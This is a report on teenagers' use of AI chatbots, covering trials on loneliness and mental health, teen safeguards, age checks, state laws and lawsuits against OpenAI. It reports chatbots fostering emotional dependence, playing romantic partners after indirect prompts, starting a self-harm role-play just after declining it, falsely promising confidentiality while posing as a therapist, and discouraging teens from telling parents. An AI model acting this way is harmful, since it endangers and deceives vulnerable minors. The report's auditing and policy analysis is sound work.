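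The study is less informative about the direction of cause and effect than its length suggests. The second questionnaire measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time. Someone whose best friend moved away during the year might see fewer people, feel worse and chat more, without the chatbot causing any of it. The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Heavy chatbot users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues corrected for these differences statistically, but that can't account for every difference between the people who left and those who stayed.

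### What randomized trials found

In a randomized trial, chance decides who uses a chatbot, so existing loneliness can't be the reason that one group uses it more.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did the reverse, taking AI away from 625 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked for messages sent to ChatGPT from other devices.

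Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the other group. This small effect would move a person of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. People who gave up AI also met more people in person and reported more social support, but their mood and general well-being did not improve significantly. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a further survey.

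Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of these people, so most were not looking for company. Some wrote afterwards that they had asked family, friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, though only 7.7% of the comments mentioned this. The result may therefore be relevant to the many teenagers who use chatbots mainly for schoolwork. A girl who asks ChatGPT about a history assignment has less reason to send a classmate a message that might have started a conversation. But teenagers spend most weekdays surrounded by people their own age, so the effect on them could be quite different.

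The trial has some weaknesses. People who gave up AI for two weeks knew they were doing so, so they may have made an effort to be sociable or expected to feel better. They could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the other group, which may be why more of them stayed to the end (86% versus 74%). The trial also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably excluded those most attached to AI.

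Two other trials gave people a chatbot instead. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one with 296 first-semester university students, who are closer in age to the teenagers in Hinduja and Patchin's survey. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The chatbot worked no better than the journal, and only the students who texted a fellow student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

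In the other trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to Replika while others played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

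These results don't suggest that a few weeks with a chatbot make the average person much more or much less lonely. They can't rule out serious harm to a few people, because an average can stay the same while one participant in a hundred gets much worse. None of the trials focused on 13- to 17-year-olds, and all were too short to detect slow changes.

Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, and her co-authors warn that young people who rely on AI may miss chances to learn relationship skills from other people, according to ASU News' *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026). This is plausible, since a companion that always agrees gives a teenager little practice in settling an argument. But it is a prediction that would take years to test.

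### Evidence that chatbots help

The best evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed for treatment. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) describes a trial of one such chatbot, Therabot, with 210 adults. Therabot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and disordered eating more than being on a waiting list did. This doesn't show that it is as good as a therapist, and the researchers point out that ordinary companion chatbots have not been trained or tested for this work.

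A larger trial in Israel assigned 995 distressed university students aged 18 to 35 to an AI platform, in-person group therapy or a waiting list, according to ReachMD. Baranwal (2026) reports in *Conversational AI platform provides Modest Mental Health Benefits in Students* that the platform modestly improved anxiety and depression over 12 weeks, with no serious adverse effects.

Evidence on ordinary chatbots is more mixed. De Freitas, who led the study of manipulative goodbyes, also led a 2026 paper, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, which Zhang and colleagues cite among the studies that found benefits. The trial with first-semester students found no reduction in loneliness. Both findings could be right if talking to a chatbot eases loneliness for an evening without changing how lonely someone is in general.

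The survey by Surgo Health and the Jed Foundation fits this explanation. In the Jed Foundation's *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era*, short-term relief after using AI was common but did not consistently lead to good experiences over time. Neutral or bad experiences were more common among young people who used AI as a substitute for care than among those who also had other support. The direction of cause is also unclear in this comparison, because people without other support may have had worse problems from the start.

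Even short-term relief can matter to a teenager who has nobody else to turn to. AJMC (2026) reports that four in ten American teenagers who had a major depressive episode in the past year received no mental health services. For a boy who can't tell his parents he is depressed, the realistic alternative to a chatbot at midnight may be lying awake alone rather than talking to a therapist. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who had sought mental health advice from chatbots called it helpful, though their answers measure satisfaction rather than recovery.

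### Chatbots as a bridge to proven help

In *Conversational AI and young people's mental health* (2026), Jessica Schleider, a researcher at Northwestern University, and Rob Morris, who runs the online mental health service Koko, argue that adolescents already turn to general chatbots for support, so asking whether they should is no longer useful. They think chatbots now respond badly to distress in two opposite ways. Some refuse to talk or just give a crisis number, which a teenager may take as a dismissal. Others keep talking and offer untested, therapy-like support, which may feel comforting but can reinforce false beliefs or dependence.

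They propose that when a girl types that everything is hopeless, the chatbot should offer her a short, structured exercise outside the conversation. Psychologists call this a single-session intervention, because it is meant to help even if the person never comes back. Its content is fixed, so researchers can test it in advance, which they can't do with a conversation that takes a different course each time.

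Such sessions have a better record with teenagers than chatbots do. In a large randomized trial of adolescents with symptoms of depression, two online sessions reduced those symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive alternative. In another study, social media users who received a session designed for crises were more than twice as likely to use the resources it offered as those who received a standard crisis-line message. In a recent study of 12 sessions for American adults with depression, all 12 had immediate benefits, but only two still improved symptoms over the following four weeks.

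The main weakness of the proposal is that this evidence covers only the sessions themselves. None of the studies that Schleider and Morris describe tested a chatbot that detected a teenager's distress and sent them to a session. Chatbots still often miss indirect hints of distress. Even when a chatbot detects them, the teenager might decline the session, since they may have chosen a chatbot because they wanted to talk.

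Laura Erickson-Schroth, the Jed Foundation's chief medical officer, says that general AI tools often don't lead users to support from adults or professionals. Schleider and Morris could reply that this describes current chatbots, whose design they want to change. But a company that earns more when users keep chatting has little reason to send them elsewhere.

Schleider and Morris also have a stake in the answer. OpenAI and Character.AI pay Koko for partnerships to support their users' mental health, and Schleider is an unpaid adviser to Koko. Schleider and Morris both worked on some of the studies they cite. The partnerships might make it easier to run the missing trial, in which researchers would randomly assign distressed teenagers to a single-session exercise or the chatbot's usual reply, then check on both groups months later.

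## Safeguards proposed and adopted

In Florida Atlantic University's release, Hinduja calls for six safeguards: judgment-free conversations between adults and teenagers, AI literacy teaching in schools, content filters, protocols for responding to mental health crises, reliable age verification and regular independent audits. Companies and legislators have adopted versions of several, mostly after May 2025, when the survey probably took place. The teenagers' answers therefore can't be used to judge whether today's safeguards work.

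### Conversations and AI literacy

Talking with a parent makes it more likely that an adult will hear about a chatbot's bad reply, though it can't prevent one. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who had sought mental health advice from chatbots had told no one. The American Academy of Pediatrics, in guidance updated in June 2026, suggests that parents ask low-stakes questions, such as how a teenager's friends use AI. It also lists warning signs, including changes in sleep, social withdrawal and mentions of an AI friend. The guidance cites no trial of such conversations, but they have little downside unless a parent turns them into inspections of private messages.

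AI literacy lessons teach students how chatbots work and when to doubt them. The lessons could reduce the harm from false information, and students who know that companies store chats may share fewer secrets. They will probably do less against manipulation, because people respond socially to chatbots even when they know they are talking to a program. The share of teenagers who report manipulation could rise, because students would learn to recognize it.

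### Content filters

A content filter checks a user's message or a chatbot's draft reply and blocks anything in a forbidden category. Companies also train their models to refuse certain requests. Both could reduce how often chatbots have inappropriate conversations or encourage dangerous acts.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI began adding a set of protections called ChatGPT for Teens to teenagers' accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

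The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares replies to the same prompts before and after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play in both periods, but indirect prompts still elicited it. When a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", ChatGPT answered as a partner would. It also declined to role-play a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence.

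ChatGPT's friendly style hardly changed. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me" both before and after the launch. The filters seem to work much better against direct requests for romance than against attachment that grows gradually.

Filters can also block things teenagers need, such as information about puberty or advice on helping a suicidal friend. The institute found that ChatGPT's advice on puberty, coming out and family conflict was generally suitable, so its filters don't seem to have blocked these subjects.

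### Crisis protocols and parental alerts

A mental health response protocol sets out what a chatbot should do when a user seems to be in danger, such as naming a hotline or urging them to tell an adult. Such a protocol could reduce replies that encourage self-harm. But if the survey counted these crisis replies as exposure to suicidal messages, a better protocol might raise the 13.0% figure.

Psychiatrists advising the institute decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts warranted a referral. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

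| The reply included | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute concludes that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals, but only 6% of replies after the launch did not encourage the teenager to talk to a trusted adult. At least three quarters of the replies that missed a referral must therefore have included that advice.

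Hotline referrals fell most sharply for depression, from 63% to 3%, and fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which called for them. Teenagers who see too many unnecessary referrals may stop reading them. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two test periods, so the new teen protections may not have caused these differences.

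*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that its own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. Both findings could be true, because hotline messages can increase when more teenagers mention a crisis or when the chatbot shows them more often when they aren't needed.

Parents who link their account to their teenager's can also receive alerts about self-harm and, since August, eating disorders. The institute's testers discussed these subjects explicitly on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour, without triggering an alert. OpenAI objected that alerts don't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, so the delay doesn't explain every failure. Faster alerts are possible, since some of the teen mental health apps the institute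 tested phoned a parent within 15 minutes.

Alerting parents reduces teenagers' privacy and can be dangerous. One of the institute's fictional teenagers, 14-year-old Amara, lived with an abusive father. The institute counted the lack of an alert in her case as a failure, but telling such a father about his daughter's messages could put her at greater risk.

### Age checks

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, describes three ways a company can check a user's age: asking for a birthdate, estimating age from behavior, or requiring proof such as a driver's license. These checks determine who gets the protections for teenagers, but they don't make a chatbot's replies safer.

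OpenAI estimates age from signals such as the subjects a person discusses and when they use ChatGPT. To test this, the institute registered accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about middle school, puberty and other signs of youth. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the user was 13, but it never switched an account to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that an estimate can take up to two weeks and that users get some added protections in the meantime. The test was too short to show that the accounts would never have switched, but a two-week delay would still give a 13-year-old time for many conversations before the switch.

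Age estimates can also mistake adults for teenagers. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026), people placed in the teen version by mistake can verify their age to leave it. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users. If 900 million of them were adults and OpenAI misjudged 1%, nine million adults would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. Classifying people as teenagers more readily would protect more children but misclassify more adults.

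### Independent audits

Independent audits check whether the other safeguards work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's test shows how useful such audits can be, but outsiders using test accounts see only the replies to their own prompts. The institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists several unknowns, including how many families have linked their accounts and how often the system fails to send an alert. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could answer these questions, but more people might then see teenagers' private conversations.

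ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media, which runs the institute, receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. This funding is a reason to worry about lenient ratings, but the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk".

### What other companies have done

JCOTS describes the protections other companies had adopted or announced by August 2026. Meta announced settings that let parents block particular AI characters, switch off chats with all of them, or see what subjects their teenager discusses with AI. Google lets children under 13 use its chatbot only through an account their parents control, and the chatbot has safeguards against simulating intimacy or acting as a companion for all minors. JCOTS notes that Common Sense Media still rates these companies' chatbots as high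 or unacceptable risk, and that parental controls require parents to manage different settings on every product.

Character.AI went further, announcing in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). Australia's eSafety Commissioner lists the restriction as in force from that date. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about how the company would identify minors.

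The ban did not address the conversations Character.AI had already stored. In November 2026, with the company in bankruptcy, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale of those chats. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) argued that the court should first establish whether the company had a legal right to the data used to build its models. In an earlier test, one of Character.AI's chatbots, posing as a therapist, had promised that anything the user shared would stay between the two of them.

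A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid of more than $32 million and plans to keep the service running, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Adults' chats will transfer to the buyer, but under-18 accounts and their data will not. The announcement doesn't specify whether Character.AI will delete the minors' data, and chats by teenagers who registered as adults may well transfer. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

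The sale is relevant to the most common bad experience in the survey, an uncomfortable request for personal information. None of Hinduja's six proposals directly addresses how long companies keep what teenagers tell them. JCOTS suggests that minors' accounts should, by default, keep no data between chats and not allow companies to train models on those chats. The Academy of Pediatrics advises families to choose the most protective privacy settings and remind teenagers that they don't have to tell a chatbot the truth.

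### State and federal law

JCOTS counted around 100 chatbot bills proposed by legislators in 34 states in 2026, 16 of which became law. A White House executive order had discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety, so several states focused on minors.

In 2025, New York passed the first law specifically about chatbots, as part of its state budget. It requires companies that run AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The law does not define "reasonable", and JCOTS warns that such terms are hard to clarify without an agency that can write technical rules.

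California's SB 243, also passed in 2025, is more detailed. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a protocol to prevent the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a company knows a user is a minor, its chatbot must not produce sexually explicit material for them. It must also tell them it isn't human and remind them every three hours to take a break. Several other states have used the law as a model.

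The California law has gaps. Its extra protections don't cover a 14-year-old who has convinced a company that she is 19. A boy who chats for an hour each night never sees a reminder that appears every three hours. How a company measures time also matters. The institute's testers used ChatGPT for three hours at a stretch, split across several chats, without seeing a break reminder. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators added exemptions that industry had requested, including for video games and smart speakers.

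By August 2026, Congress had passed no chatbot law. JCOTS lists four main bills:

| Bill | Main provisions | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Would bar minors from AI companions and require age verification | Introduced |
| SAFE BOTs Act | Would require break reminders and crisis policies for minors, and block state laws on the same matters | Introduced |
| CHATBOT Act | Would prohibit advertising that implies a chatbot has a professional license | Introduced |
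| KIDS Act | Would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, and to give minors crisis resources and break reminders | Passed by the House |

The SAFE BOTs Act would also require a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. The study would help fill the biggest gap in the evidence, but its results would come years after the rules.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

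On 14 October 2026, attorneys general in eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) names them as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards.

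Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents, friends or the authorities, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The allegation closely resembles two items in Hinduja and Patchin's survey.

OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry. Fortune notes that the allegations may all predate ChatGPT for Teens, though the states doubt that the current version is any safer.

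The states are suing OpenAI under consumer protection laws, arguing that it misled people about ChatGPT's safety. Proving this may be easier than proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. Such lawsuits can also lead companies to change their products without a verdict. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state.

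### Whether to bar minors

Common Sense Media wants to keep everyone under 18 off AI companions. It argues that these products encourage attachment by claiming to have real feelings, and that its testers easily got around their protections for teenagers. If such protections keep failing, excluding minors may be the only reliable safeguard. In October 2026, its institute extended this argument to ChatGPT, urging OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company can offer a safe version.

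The Academy of Pediatrics considers it unrealistic and unhelpful to advise most families to avoid all chatbots, since search engines, games and social media now include them. It also sees possible benefits, such as practice for relationships and support for teenagers with autism or limited English. Its guidance lists Hinduja and Patchin's article as a reference, but takes its figure for romantic use, 8%, from Common Sense Media.

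The two positions are closer than they seem. The Academy is much more worried about companion chatbots than about general assistants, and it cites Common Sense Media's advice against companions without disputing it. A pediatrician could tell a 14-year-old to avoid Replika but use ChatGPT for homework without contradicting either position.

Disagreement is sharper over general assistants. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers off AI to making an earlier generation wait until 18 to use the internet. OpenAI reports that nearly nine in ten of its teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. The company benefits from keeping them as users, but a ban would take a study tool away from many teenagers who have had no bad experience with it.

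The evidence for banning companions is stronger than the evidence for banning assistants. Companions did far worse than assistants in Brewster and colleagues' simulated emergencies, and they are less useful for schoolwork. A ban would still take away a source of comfort from some lonely teenagers, and others might move to apps with weaker protections.

A ban on companion apps wouldn't stop people from using chatbots as companions. JCOTS considers the distinction between companions and other chatbots meaningless for policy because people can use either for emotional support or romance, as some teenagers already do with ChatGPT.

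JCOTS recommends regulating chatbots according to what they do, whatever companies call them. Romantic conversation would be off by default for everyone, and parents would decide whether to loosen the restrictions on a minor's account. Companies also couldn't use manipulative designs that make it harder to leave a chat than to stay. This ban would apply to users of every age, so it would protect even a 13-year-old who had registered as an adult.
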